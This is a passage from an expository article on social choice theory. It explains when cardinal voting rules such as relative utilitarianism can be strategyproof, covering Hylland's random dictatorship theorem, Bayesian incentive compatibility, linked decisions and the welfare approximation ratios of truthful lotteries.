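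Suppose P's share then approaches 60 percent. That share can't depend on what Paula thinks of Q and R, because she would switch to any other report with P on top that gave P a larger share. Dutta and colleagues then argue that the split is also 60 to 40 if Paula is the one who is almost indifferent, and that the same split holds for every other pair of favourites.

The remaining step is to show that a compromise can't win. Suppose the compromise, R, had some chance of winning when Paula put P first and Quentin put Q first. Under a strategyproof rule, raising R's score in a report can't lower R's chance, because otherwise someone with one of the two sets of utilities would gain by reporting the other. So R must still have some chance when Paula and Quentin both rate it almost as highly as their favourites.

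Rita now takes Paula's place. She likes R best, P almost as much, and Q not at all. Quentin still likes Q best and R almost as much, so by the earlier steps R gets 60 percent and Q gets 40. Rita cares almost only about avoiding Q, so she would copy Paula's report if it left Q with less than 40 percent. Paula's report must therefore leave Q at least 40 percent. The same argument with someone in Quentin's place shows that P must get at least 60 percent, which leaves nothing for R.

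For larger groups, Dutta and colleagues treat two people as one by making them submit the same report. If the theorem holds for the smaller group, the merged person has a fixed chance of being the dictator. When the two report separately, they split that chance. The split can't depend on anyone else's report, because that person could then change her report to alter the split in her favor.

The step showing that the split is the same for Paula and Quentin has a gap. The original argument takes the limit as both people go from nearly indifferent to completely indifferent, and assumes that the order doesn't matter. But it can. For example, x/(x + y) approaches 0 if x goes to zero first and 1 if y does. John Hegeman of Stanford University spotted the mistake, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) published an erratum, in which they could prove only that one share is no larger than the other. To prove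 that the shares are equal, they needed another assumption, such as that an option everyone ranks last never wins, and they could not show that this assumption was unnecessary.

*The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (Nandeibam, 2013) gives an independent proof of the theorem, similar to Hylland's. It defines a group's power as the chance that the group's shared favourite wins when everybody else backs a single rival. The combined power of two separate groups is the sum of their powers, so each person must have a fixed share.

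### Differences too small to notice

The proof relies on people who like two options almost equally. Dutta and colleagues therefore ask what happens if nobody can feel a difference smaller than some amount η, which they call the grid size.

With two people and three options, a strategyproof rule can do slightly better than random dictatorship. If the two people have different favourites, each favourite normally wins half the time. But if both people rate the remaining option at 0.5 or more, that option gets a small chance of winning, taken equally from the two favourites. This rule satisfies unanimity and responds to strength of preference.

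The compromise can win with a probability of at most η/(1 + η), which is about 9 percent if the smallest noticeable difference is 0.1 and about 1 percent if it is 0.01. Rita's case shows why. Suppose she values R, P and Q at 1, 0.9 and 0, while Quentin puts Q first and R a close second. If she is honest, R and Q each win half the time, and her expected utility is 0.5. If she claims to like P best and R second, P and Q each win about 45 percent of the time and R wins about 9 percent, so her expected utility is still 0.5. If the compromise had a larger chance, she would gain by lying.

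A coarse ballot doesn't have this effect, because it depends on how finely people's actual strength of preference can vary. If P were really worth 0.99 to Rita, the same lie would give her 0.54, even if the ballot only allowed steps of 0.1. As the grid gets finer, the advantage over random dictatorship also disappears. Dutta and colleagues prove that if a sequence of strategyproof rules satisfying unanimity converges as the grid spacing approaches zero, its limit must be a random dictatorship.

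### Two options, and ties for first place

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, satisfies unanimity, and has no dictator. It ignores strength of preference, but any strategyproof rule for two options has to. Everyone wants the option they prefer to have the highest possible chance of being chosen, so if reporting a stronger preference raised that chance, everyone would report one.

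Ties for first place also complicate the theorem. If A and B are Ana's tied favourites, random dictatorship doesn't determine which to choose when she is drawn. Hylland and Nandeibam show that, when such ties are allowed, any strategyproof and unanimous rule is a weak random dictatorship, which gives each person a fixed share of the probability and divides it among that person's tied favourites. Not every weak random dictatorship is strategyproof. For example, if the rule gave Ana's share to whichever of A and B Ben said he liked less, he could gain by misreporting which one that was.

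A common solution is random serial dictatorship, which puts everyone in a random order. The first person keeps only her favourites, the next keeps only his favourites among those, and so on. This is strategyproof, but it can waste opportunities. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four voters and four options:

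| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | W and Y tied, then X, then Z |
| 2 | X and Z tied, then W, then Y |
| 3 | W, Z, X, Y |
| 4 | X, Y, W, Z |

Y wins if voter 1 goes first and voter 4 second, because voter 1 keeps W and Y and voter 4 prefers Y. Overall, W and X each win with probability 5/12, and Y and Z each win with probability 1/12. All four voters would be better off with a fair coin toss between W and X, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

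Brandl and colleagues prove that no way of handling ties avoids the conflict. With at least four people and four options, any extension of random dictatorship that treats all people and all options alike must sometimes miss an opportunity of this kind or let someone gain by lying. This holds even if a lie counts as successful only when it would benefit everyone who ranks the options as the liar does.

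### Does continuity force a rule to ignore strength?

Hylland's theorem doesn't apply to rules that violate unanimity, such as Ana's lottery. Ehlers and colleagues replace unanimity with continuity, the requirement that a small change in a report cause only a small change in the lottery.

Strategyproofness by itself almost always forces a rule to ignore the zero point and unit of a person's utility scale. Ana ranks lotteries the same way whether her utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 or 1,000, 600 and 0. If the two reports led to different lotteries, she would submit whichever report gave her the better one. A strategyproof rule can therefore treat the reports differently only if she is indifferent between the resulting lotteries, and requiring the rule to be continuous removes that exception. A continuous strategyproof rule thus in effect normalizes people's utilities.

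The second, stronger result is that if the rule is also uniformly continuous, it can use only rankings. Uniform continuity means that one standard of closeness applies everywhere, including where all utilities are close to zero. Suppose Ana reports either (0.001, 0.0006, 0) or (0.001, 0.0001, 0). These reports differ by only 0.0005, so the rule must give them almost the same lottery. Since the rule ignores the unit, it must also give almost the same lottery to (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0). Shrinking the numbers further brings the small reports as close together as we like without changing their lotteries, so the two lotteries must be identical.

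Ehlers and colleagues argue that a small mistake in stating tiny utilities should not greatly affect the result. This makes sense if utilities have a real unit. In one of their examples, a community chooses where to put a public facility, and each person's utility depends on travel time or cost. If someone's travel time or cost is nearly the same for every site, a rule might reasonably ignore how that person compares them. But range normalization is designed to discard the absolute size of these differences. On its zero-to-one scale, middle scores of 0.6 and 0.1 are far apart, and uniform continuity allows the rule to treat them differently. Ana's lottery is uniformly continuous on this scale.

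Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, point out this dependence on unnormalized utilities and require continuity only for normalized ones. They study lotteries that give each person one object. They show that with three people and three objects, a strategyproof rule must use only rankings if it is continuous in this sense, leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and lets nobody change what others get without changing their own lottery. Whether this holds for more people is an open question. The result doesn't carry over directly to voting, where everyone gets the same outcome.

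### Narrower demands

One way to avoid these theorems is to require less than strategyproofness. *Weak strategyproofness in randomized social choice* counts a lie as successful only if it raises expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the liar's ranking. Some lotteries that are more attractive than random dictatorship meet this weaker requirement. But Ana knows that B is worth 0.6 to her, so she has a reason to lie if lying raises her expected utility at that value, even if it wouldn't at 0.9.

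Lederer (2025) instead requires honesty to be best only for utilities in some chosen set. Even so, if voters are nearly indifferent between their two favourite options, a rule that never chooses an option everyone ranks below another can hardly be more decisive than a random dictatorship that gives each voter an equal chance. The proof of Hylland's theorem depends on the same kind of voters.

People's preferences may also have some known structure. Suppose the options lie along a road, and everyone likes a site less the farther it is from their favourite. If the rule chooses the median of the reported favourites, lying can move the result only away from a person's own favourite, so nobody has a reason to lie. Nobody is a dictator, and compromises can win. But this rule, too, uses only people's favourites. The continuity theorems of Ehlers and colleagues also apply to preferences like these,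 because the theorems don't depend on which rankings are possible.

### What this means for range and variance normalization

Both formulas satisfy unanimity, because an option that is everyone's favourite gets the highest normalized score on every report and therefore the highest total. Neither is a random dictatorship, so by Hylland's theorem neither can be strategyproof when there are three or more options.

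A different formula wouldn't help either. Range-normalized and variance-normalized reports contain the same information, since we can calculate either from the other. Hylland's theorem covers every way of turning that information into a decision, including adding the scores, multiplying them or using them to set the chances in a lottery. Under any rule that responds to strength of preference and always chooses an option if everyone likes it best, someone will sometimes have a reason to lie.

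Normalization is still useful, because if a rule depends on the zero and unit of people's utilities, they can also manipulate it by rescaling them. Ehlers and colleagues show that choosing each option with a probability proportional to its total utility isn't strategyproof, because doubling one's utilities changes the chances. Range normalization prevents this, but Ana could still gain by misreporting her utility for B, her middle option. With honest normalized reports, A would win 43 percent of the time and B 57 percent. If she scored B at 0, A's chance would rise to 55 percent, and her expected utility would rise from 0.77 to 0.82.

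The theorems show that lying sometimes helps, but not how often or how much. A rule is not strategyproof even if only one person could gain by lying, and only slightly, in one unlikely situation. Hylland's theorem is therefore compatible with Ana's earlier case, in which a voter who was one of many and unsure about the race lost little or nothing by being honest.

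## Is honesty possible when people are unsure what others will report?

Suppose Ana and Ben rank A, B and C under the Borda count, scaled so that first place earns 1 point, second place half a point and third place nothing. Ana's true ranking is A, B, C. If she knew that Ben's was B, A, C, she could turn a tie between A and B into a win for A by moving C up to second place. But if Ben's ranking is C, B, A, the same lie makes C win instead of producing a three-way tie. If she thinks all six of Ben's possible rankings are equally likely, the lie leaves A's chance of winning at 64 percent and shifts 25 percentage points of the chance of winning from B to C, so she does better to be honest.

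A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is each person's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. This is weaker than strategyproofness because a lie may help in some cases, as long as it doesn't help on average. Whether honesty is best also depends on a person's beliefs. For example, if Ana expects Ben to rank option A last, and she likes option B nearly as much as A, she gains by ranking B first.

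Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, shows that when beliefs treat all options alike, rules that use only rankings can make honesty best without lowering anyone's expected utility. For any ranking rule that no other ranking rule improves on for everybody, there is one that gives each person the same expected utility and makes honesty best. Honesty is harder to achieve under rules that use strength of preference.

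### Two people and a compromise

In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) study two people with opposite rankings of three options. Let one be Paula, from the proof of Hylland's theorem, who ranks them P, R, Q, and the other be Quentin, who ranks them Q, R, P. Each knows the other's ranking but not how much the other likes the compromise, R. On a zero-to-one scale, R is worth t to Paula and s to Quentin, where t and s are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

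P and Q each total 1, and R totals t + s, so relative utilitarianism picks R when t + s is more than 1. Otherwise P and Q tie, and we can toss a coin.

If Quentin is honest and Paula reports r, R wins with probability r. Her expected utility is r × t + (1 − r) × 1/2, so she should report 1 if R's utility to her, t, is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. Whether people overstate or understate R depends on which option wins when R does not. If P always won in that case, Paula would always understate R and Quentin would always overstate it.

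A cleverer way of choosing between P and Q can't solve the problem. Börgers and Postl explain this by comparing the compromise to a public good, such as a bridge, to which people contribute chances of getting their own favourite instead of money. To keep Paula honest, she must give up t percentage points of P for each extra point of R, as in the truthful lottery described earlier. R's chance rises one for one with her report, so in total she gives up a t²/2 chance of P, which averages 1/6. Quentin also gives up an average of 1/6 from his chance of Q. Their combined contribution of 1/3 is too small, because R is supposed to win half the time and that half has to come out of the chances of P and Q.

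If they were paying in money, a fixed fee could cover the shortfall. But each person starts with only half a chance to give up, and someone who values R at 1 already gives up all of it. Unequal starting chances don't help, because each person needs at least a half to cover the most they might have to give up.

Börgers and Postl prove that no rule can always choose the option with the highest total and keep both people honest. This holds for any distribution with a density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, even if the total weights one person more than the other.

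Economists call the best honest rule the second-best rule. One simple honest rule is to choose R if both people say they prefer it to a coin toss, and to toss the coin otherwise. Neither person can gain by lying, whatever the other says. (Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people could have any preferences, and these two are known to disagree.) With uniform values, the expected total is 1.125, compared with 1 for the coin toss alone and 1.167 if the rule could use both people's true values. The second-best rule must do at least as well as this simple rule, so it loses at most 3.6 percent of the ideal total of 1.167. Börgers and Postl, who mostly had to find second-best rules numerically, call the loss "surprisingly small".

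### Any number of people and options

The results of many models of this kind depend heavily on the assumption that people's preferences are independent. When people can pay money, a designer can sometimes use correlations between their preferences to make honesty and efficiency compatible. Börgers and Postl left open whether correlation would help without money.

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that an ex ante Pareto efficient rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if it is a dictatorship. A rule here turns everyone's reported utilities into a lottery over the options. It is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule would give somebody a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one, where the expectation is taken before people learn their own preferences. It is Bayesian incentive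 compatible if each person maximizes their expected utility by reporting honestly when everyone else does. The theorem covers any number of people and options from two upwards, and each person's utility for each option is a number between 0 and 1 that only they know.

The only substantial assumption is that people's utilities have a joint density with full support. This means every region of possible combinations of everyone's utilities has positive probability, and any exact value has probability zero. Preferences can otherwise be correlated in any way.

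The proof first shows that an efficient rule must give each person a fixed weight and choose the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities. Rules can use lotteries, so any mixture of two rules is also a rule, and the set of expected utilities that rules can achieve is convex. Every efficient point in a convex set maximizes some weighted sum.

The second step is the extremization lemma. Unless one person has all the weight, someone has a positive weight of at most one half. Suppose this is Ana, whose utilities for A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. By the lemma, she should report 1, 0.5 and 0, moving her best option to the top of the scale and her worst to the bottom. These changes can't hurt her, because they can affect the result only by making A win or C lose. Full support means there is always some chance that they decide the outcome, so on average she strictly gains.

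The limit of one half matters because a person with more weight may have nothing to gain by stretching. If Ana had a weight of 0.8 and scored A more than 0.25 above C, the others, with a combined weight of 0.2, could not put C ahead of A.

With only two options, the stretched report is always 1 for one option and 0 for the other, so a weighted sum of utilities becomes a weighted majority vote. Kikuchi and Koriyama had earlier found this pattern among groups, such as states or parties, that vote on behalf of their members. Each group does best to cast all its weight for its majority's choice, although all would be better off if none did.

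### What if the rule stretches everyone's report first?

Range normalization removes the incentive for the particular lie that drives the theorem, extremizing a report, because it already moves everybody's best option to 1 and worst to 0. It would turn Ana's honest 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 into 1, 0.6 and 0. If she extremized her report first, B would get 0.5 instead of 0.6, which misstates her preferences and could give her a worse outcome.

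Whether the theorem applies to a normalized rule depends on which numbers we treat as people's welfare. If welfare is raw utility, the theorem applies, but relative utilitarianism isn't efficient in the required sense, so we can't tell from the theorem whether people will be honest. Majority voting between two options shows that they can be. Suppose two people prefer X by 0.1 and a third prefers Y by 0.9. X wins, and nobody has a reason to lie. But if they didn't yet know which of the three they would be, they would all prefer a rule that chose Y.

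If welfare is instead the normalized utility, relative utilitarianism is efficient, but the full-support assumption fails. With three options, a person's raw utilities can lie anywhere in a cube. Normalized utilities always include a 1 and a 0, so they lie on six of the cube's twelve edges, which have no volume, and no density over the cube can describe them.

A related theorem by Ehlers and colleagues has the same gap. They prove that if each person's beliefs about the others don't depend on her own preferences, a rule that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities is Bayesian incentive compatible only if it is a dictatorship. In their proof, doubling one person's utilities makes her favourite win more often, even though her ranking of lotteries hasn't changed. This can't happen under a Bayesian incentive compatible rule that responds continuously to reports. Range normalization cancels the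 doubling, so the proof doesn't apply to relative utilitarianism.

Börgers and Postl's theorem applies to normalized utilities, since their model normalizes them from the start, but it covers only two people who are known to disagree. In a less special case, Ben is equally likely to have any of the six rankings, and his middle option can have any value. Under relative utilitarianism, Ana can then expect a utility of 0.82 if she honestly reports B's value as 0.6, and 0.88 if she reports it as 0.

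As Ana raises her report for B from just above 0, three quarters of any probability B gains comes from A and the rest from C, whatever her current report. Honesty would be best for every possible value of B only if the share taken from A always equalled that value. In a large group in which all near ties are equally likely, the share is one half, again whatever her report. None of these papers proves that relative utilitarianism fails for all beliefs, but the share would equal her report only under very particular beliefs.

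### A ballot with two grades

Honesty fails when people can report any value for a middle option, so one could limit the values they can report. Kim does this for three options. Voters give 1 to their first choice, 0 to their last, and one of two scores to the option in the middle. The designer sets those two scores so that voters want to choose between them honestly.

In Kim's example, two people have independent preferences, all rankings are equally likely, and the middle option's value is uniform between 0 and 1. The available scores are about 0.35 and 0.85. Ana's choices look like this:

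| Ana's score for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0.81 |

The higher score gives B 20 more percentage points, about 14 from A and 6 from C, so she gains from the trade if her value for B is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The two scores are also the average values of a middle option below and above that cutoff, so they represent voters' values as accurately as two grades allow.

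With two grades, the two people's expected total utility is 1.625. The Borda count, the best ranking-based rule here, gives 1.583. Honest reports under relative utilitarianism would give 1.639, so using two grades closes about three quarters of the gap between the Borda count and that total.

Kim proves that an honest rule of this kind beats every ranking rule on total utility whenever there are at least five people, their preferences are independent and follow the same distribution, and all options are alike in advance. The result also holds for two or four people if middle options aren't too popular on average. With more than three options, though, Kim's rule uses strength of preference only when everyone has the same top three, so the improvement may be very small.

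The assumption that options are alike in advance is also demanding. An election with known front-runners violates it. Kim cites a theorem by Majumdar and Sen that can apply when the assumption fails. For almost all independent beliefs about how others rank the options, any deterministic rule based on rankings that respects unanimity and makes honesty best is a dictatorship.

### When the designer doesn't know what people believe

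Kim's designer must know the distribution of preferences to set the two scores. Börgers and Smith (2011), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, ask what a designer can do without knowing people's preferences or their beliefs about one another. They let people's ballots depend on those beliefs rather than requiring people to report honestly whatever they believe.

Under their rule, two people each name a favourite and list the options they would accept. If the lists overlap, an option on both lists wins. Otherwise, the rule uses random dictatorship. A person who lists only her favourite can do no worse than under random dictatorship, so in equilibrium everybody expects to do at least as well, whatever they believe. When both know that they prefer some compromise to the random dictatorship lottery, they can do strictly better. For Paula and Quentin, the rule is essentially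 the earlier one, which chooses R if both accept it.

People could also ignore the option to compromise, since neither can bring one about alone, and that is an equilibrium too.

The guarantee also covers only what people expect, so someone with false beliefs may accept a compromise she would have refused had she known the other person's preferences. Börgers and Smith show that if we instead judge rules by total normalized utility in each case that actually arises, no rule does at least as well as random dictatorship in every case and better in some.

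### Linking many decisions

A single vote between two options doesn't show who cares more, but people who face several such votes can say which ones matter more to them.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, start with two people and a yes-or-no decision. Each person gains either 1 or 2 from winning rather than losing, and is equally likely to favour either side. If they disagree, we would like the one with more at stake to win. But if they were asked how much they cared, both would answer 2, so no rule can do better than tossing a coin.

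Suppose Ana and Ben face two such decisions and disagree about both. The first is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and the second is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. If they settle each decision by a coin toss, they can each expect 1.5. Suppose instead that each marks exactly one decision as important, and a marked vote beats an unmarked one. Ana marks the first and Ben the second, so each wins the decision they marked and gets 2.

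If Ana has no idea what Ben will do, marking either decision raises her chance of winning it by the same amount, so she wants to mark the one she cares about more. The person with less at stake can still win, because someone who cares equally about both decisions has to mark one anyway. When the two people disagree about a decision, the winner's stake averages 1.5 with a coin toss and 1.75 if the person with more at stake always wins. Linking two decisions raises the average from 1.5 to 1.625, which recovers half the loss from the coin toss.

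Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to any decision that people face many times. Their target can be any ex ante efficient rule. Each person reports preferences for all the decisions at once, and the reports must match the expected distribution. In the example, a person facing 100 decisions must claim to favour "yes" strongly, "yes" weakly, "no" weakly and "no" strongly in 25 decisions each. The target rule treats these claims as true.

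In one equilibrium, people tell as few lies as their budget permits, and the results approach those of the target rule with honest reports as the number of decisions grows. With many decisions, every other equilibrium gives people nearly the same utilities. A person who is as truthful as possible also gets nearly the target utility whatever the others do, and groups who collude gain almost nothing.

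This works only if the target rule is efficient. If Ana swaps her reports for two decisions, she gains influence where she cares less and loses it where she cares more. An efficient rule already makes the best use of her preferences, so the swap can't help her on average. If the target rule favoured whoever cared less, she would benefit from swapping.

The share of reports that must be lies shrinks slowly as more decisions are linked. With four decisions, a person's preferences match the required pattern exactly only 9 percent of the time, and on average she has to misreport her preferences on about a third of the decisions. The average share falls to about 7 percent with 100 decisions and about 0.7 percent with 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) shows that the original paper set too tight a limit on the number of lies, but that the share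 of lies still approaches zero as decisions are added and the theorem holds. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a richer procedure whose losses shrink exponentially, rather than polynomially, with the number of linked decisions.

These results don't contradict Kikuchi and Koriyama, because linking only approaches efficiency. It also needs conditions that many groups don't meet. Preferences must be independent across decisions and across people, and the value of one decision can't depend on how another turns out. The designer must also know how often each preference should occur. Someone who feels strongly about three quarters of the decisions still has to claim indifference or a weaker preference on some of them, because her budget is set for someone who feels strongly about half.

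Honesty also requires people to have similar expectations about every decision. If Ana learns that Ben agrees with her about the first proposal, she no longer needs to mark it as important. She marks the second instead, although she cares about it only half as much. If Ben opposes her there, she may beat him on the proposal that matters more to him.

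## How much welfare does a truthful rule give up?

In the electorate of P and Q supporters who all value the compromise R at 0.9, random dictatorship gives voters an average utility of about 0.5, which is 56 percent of what they would get from R. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use this kind of comparison to judge strategyproof rules. A rule's approximation ratio is its expected total of range-normalized utility divided by the best option's total, in the electorate where this fraction is smallest.

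Relative utilitarianism would have a ratio of 1 if everyone were honest. Majority voting between two options has a ratio of 1 and is also strategyproof, so a truthful rule has to give up welfare only when there are three or more options. Because the ratio describes the worst case, a rule often does better than its ratio. With Ana and Ben, for example, random dictatorship achieves welfare of 1.4 out of a possible 1.6, or 88 percent.

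### Long menus

If a rule ignores the ballots and chooses one of m options at random, nobody can gain by lying, and the expected total welfare is at least 1/m of the highest possible total. Random dictatorship guarantees a fraction of the same order, because it can never choose an option that everyone ranks a close second.

A majority vote between two randomly drawn options can be even worse. Suppose there are ten options and three equal factions. Each faction cares only about its own favourite and ranks the other factions' favourites last. The other seven options are worth almost nothing to anyone, but each beats every favourite by two to one, because two factions rank that favourite last. A favourite can win only if the rule draws two favourites, which happens for 3 of the 45 pairs. The expected total welfare is about 1/15 of the maximum, compared with 3/10 for choosing an option at random.

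Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on these rules for long menus, using only rankings:

1. With probability 3/4, choose one of the m options at random.
2. Otherwise, draw one voter at random and choose at random among that voter's √m favourite options, rounding √m down.

With 100 options, the second step chooses among one voter's ten favourites. As under random dictatorship, a voter has no reason to lie, because she wants her true favourites on the list.

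The rule always achieves at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best total. A random choice does well enough if even the best option has a fairly low total, or if most voters like many options. In the remaining case, voters like few options, but many voters like the same one. That option must be among the √m favourites of many voters, so the second step chooses it often enough.

This guarantee exceeds the 1/m that a random choice guarantees only when there are more than about 53 options. With 10,000 options, it is only 0.037 percent of the best total, compared with 0.01 percent for a random choice.

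In *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, Lee (2013) raises the guarantee to the order of 1/m^(2/3) with a rule that uses a coin toss to choose between random dictatorship and a random pick from one voter's m^(1/3) favourites.

No strategyproof rule can beat this order if it uses only rankings or only one randomly drawn voter's report. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 ordinary options and a compromise, Z. Each of 1,000 voters cares only about a different ordinary option and ranks Z last. Another 100 voters each like their own separate set of ten ordinary options, and like Z almost as much. Z's total utility is about 100, while each ordinary option's is about 2.

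A rule that draws one voter has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing a supporter of Z. That supporter ranks ten options above Z. If the rule treats all options alike but gives Z a better chance than one of those ten, she gains by swapping the two on her ballot. A truthful rule must therefore give each of the ten at least as good a chance as Z, which limits Z to a 1 in 11 chance even when a supporter is drawn. Overall, Z wins less than 1 percent of the time, and the expected total is at most about 3 percent of the best possible total.

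Lee concludes that no strategyproof rule can do better, but Lee's argument doesn't cover rules that combine several voters' strengths of preference. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen leave open whether such a rule could do better. The only upper bound they give for all strategyproof rules, when nobody is exactly indifferent between two options, is 94 percent.

That ceiling comes from an example with three voters. The first two value B at 1 and C at 0, and the third values C at 1 and B at 0. The three voters value A at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, respectively. A has the highest total, 2.3, followed by B with 2. A rule that guaranteed 94 percent of the highest total would have to choose A at least 54 percent of the time, which would leave the first voter with at most 0.838. If he claimed that A was worth almost nothing to him, B would have the highest reported total. The rule would then have to choose B often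 enough to give him at least 0.88, so he would gain by lying.

### A menu of lotteries

With three options, we can see what strength of preference adds. The quadratic lottery, which Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz devised, draws one voter at random. If that voter reports the second choice as worth t on the zero-to-one scale, the chances are:

- favourite: (4 − t²)/6
- second choice: (1 + 2t)/6
- last choice: (1 − t)²/6

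In effect, the rule offers the voter a menu of lotteries and uses the ballot to pick one. Here are four of them, with their value to Ana, who values B at 0.6:

| Ana's report for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 0.812 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 60.7% | 36.7% | 2.7% | 0.827 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.800 |

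She does best by telling the truth, as under the truthful lottery described earlier. That lottery could give her last choice a one in two chance, but this one never gives it more than a one in six chance.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found these ratios for three options and many voters:

| Rule | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|
| Random option | 0.333 |
| Random dictatorship, or a majority vote between two random options | 0.5 |
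| Best strategyproof rule that uses one drawn voter's ranking | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Quadratic lottery | 0.618 |
| Best strategyproof rule that uses rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Random dictatorship 29% of the time, quadratic lottery 71% | above 0.660 |
| Best strategyproof rule that uses one drawn voter's utilities | 0.660 to 0.750 |

They found the proportions for their mixtures partly by trial and error, then checked the guarantees by solving optimization problems on a computer. The 0.750 ceiling is easier to derive. Suppose two voters have different favourites but both value the same second choice at almost 1. A rule that draws one voter and treats all options alike can't choose that compromise more than half the time. The expected total is therefore at most about 1.5 out of 2.

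The advantage over rankings comes from adjusting to how much people like the compromise. Suppose again that 51 percent of voters like P best, 49 percent like Q best, and everyone ranks the compromise, R, second. The table gives average utility when everyone values R at 0.9 and when everyone values it at 0.1.

| Rule | R worth 0.9 | R worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best option | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.50 | 0.50 |
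| Random dictatorship 49%, coin toss between one voter's top two 51% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Random dictatorship 29%, quadratic lottery 71% | 0.63 | 0.44 |

The rule in the third row is close to the best that uses one voter's ranking. It gives R the same chance in both electorates because their rankings are the same. The last rule gives R a 33 percent chance when people value it highly and a 14 percent chance when they don't, and does better than the third in both cases. The gain is small because the last rule can respond to only one voter's feelings at a time.

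### How the bounds depend on normalization

Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, study the same problem with unit-sum utilities. They report distortion, the best total divided by the rule's expected total, so a rule with a distortion of 4 achieves a quarter of the best total in expectation.

When each voter's utilities sum to 1, the lowest distortion a deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve with n voters and m options is of order mn. A dictator who likes all options about equally gets a utility of only about 1/m from her favourite, while everyone else may get 1 from another option. Under range normalization, her favourite would count as 1, so the loss would be at most a factor of n.

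Any strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity has distortion of at least order m. Without unanimity, the lower bound for lotteries is of order √m, and some rankings-based lotteries come close, with distortion of order √(m log m). Bhaskar and Ghosh also construct strategyproof lotteries that respond to strength of preference, but their guarantee is of the same order. So for long menus, nobody has yet shown that asking for utilities instead of rankings improves the worst case under this normalization.

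These losses grow more slowly with m than the m^(2/3) rate in the range formula, because unit-sum utilities give less weight to people who like many options. In the example with 1,001 options, each supporter of Z likes eleven options almost equally, so their utility for each is about 1/11. Z's total falls from 100 to about 9, while an ordinary option's total falls only from 2 to about 1.1. The rule's share of the best total rises from at most 3 percent to at most 13 percent, although nobody's preferences or chances have changed.

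Lee argues that without normalization, when utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than about 1/m of the maximum welfare. Suppose m voters have different favourites, and only one of them cares noticeably about the result. If the outcome can't depend on which voter that is, the rule must sometimes give that voter's favourite a chance of only 1/m. Lee assumes that strategyproof rules use only rankings, but the quadratic lottery is a counterexample. The argument still works for any rule that doesn't depend on the unit of each voter's utility scale, which includes every continuous strategyproof rule.

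### Honesty from people with a clear favourite

These losses come from requiring that nobody can gain by lying. Bhaskar and Ghosh show that a rule can achieve close to the best total if people may gain slightly by lying. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) requires only that people with certain utilities cannot gain by lying.

One of his rules makes an option win for certain if all but at most k of the n voters rank it first, where k is less than half of n. Otherwise, it uses random dictatorship with equal chances. This rule is safe from a voter's lies whenever

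u(1) − u(2) ≥ k × (u(2) − u(m)),

where u(1), u(2) and u(m) are the voter's utilities for her best, second-best and worst options. On the zero-to-one scale, this means that her second choice can be worth at most 1/(k + 1).

Suppose there are 100 voters and k is 10, so an option needs 90 first places to win outright. X has 89, Z has 10, and the last voter, Nora, likes Y best, X second and Z least. If she is honest, X has an 89 percent chance of winning, Z has 10 percent and Y has 1 percent. If she ranks X first, X wins for certain, so she gives up a 1 percent chance of Y to avoid a 10 percent chance of Z.

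If X is worth 0.05 to her, she gets 0.0545 by reporting honestly and 0.05 by lying. If X is worth 0.5, she gets 0.455 by reporting honestly and 0.5 by lying. The payoffs are equal when X is worth 1/11, as the condition implies.

Lederer's rule can improve welfare. If 90 voters care only about X and the other ten only about Z, random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.82, while Lederer's rule chooses X and gives 0.90. But the condition is very strict in a large electorate. To overrule a dissenting 1 percent of a million voters, k must be 10,000, and voters can then safely report the truth only if their second choice is worth less than about 0.0001 to them.

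Another of Lederer's rules avoids this dependence on the number of voters. It picks the option that more than half of voters rank first, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among all options that anyone ranks first. Voters cannot gain by lying if their second choice is worth no more to them than the average of all the options. With three options, the second choice can be worth up to 0.5. Lederer proves that no rule based only on the positions of options in people's rankings can do much better than these two.

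Always electing the option that would beat each rival in a majority vote, when one exists, is harder still. With at least four options and enough voters, no rule that does this is safe from manipulation, even if each ranking goes with only one possible set of utilities. With three options, such a rule can be safe, but only if everyone's middle option has a utility of exactly 0.5.

Lederer also gives exact terms for the earlier negative result about voters who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites. Suppose that a rule never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another, and that for some ε above 0,

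u(1) − u(2) ≤ (ε/2) × (u(2) − u(3)).

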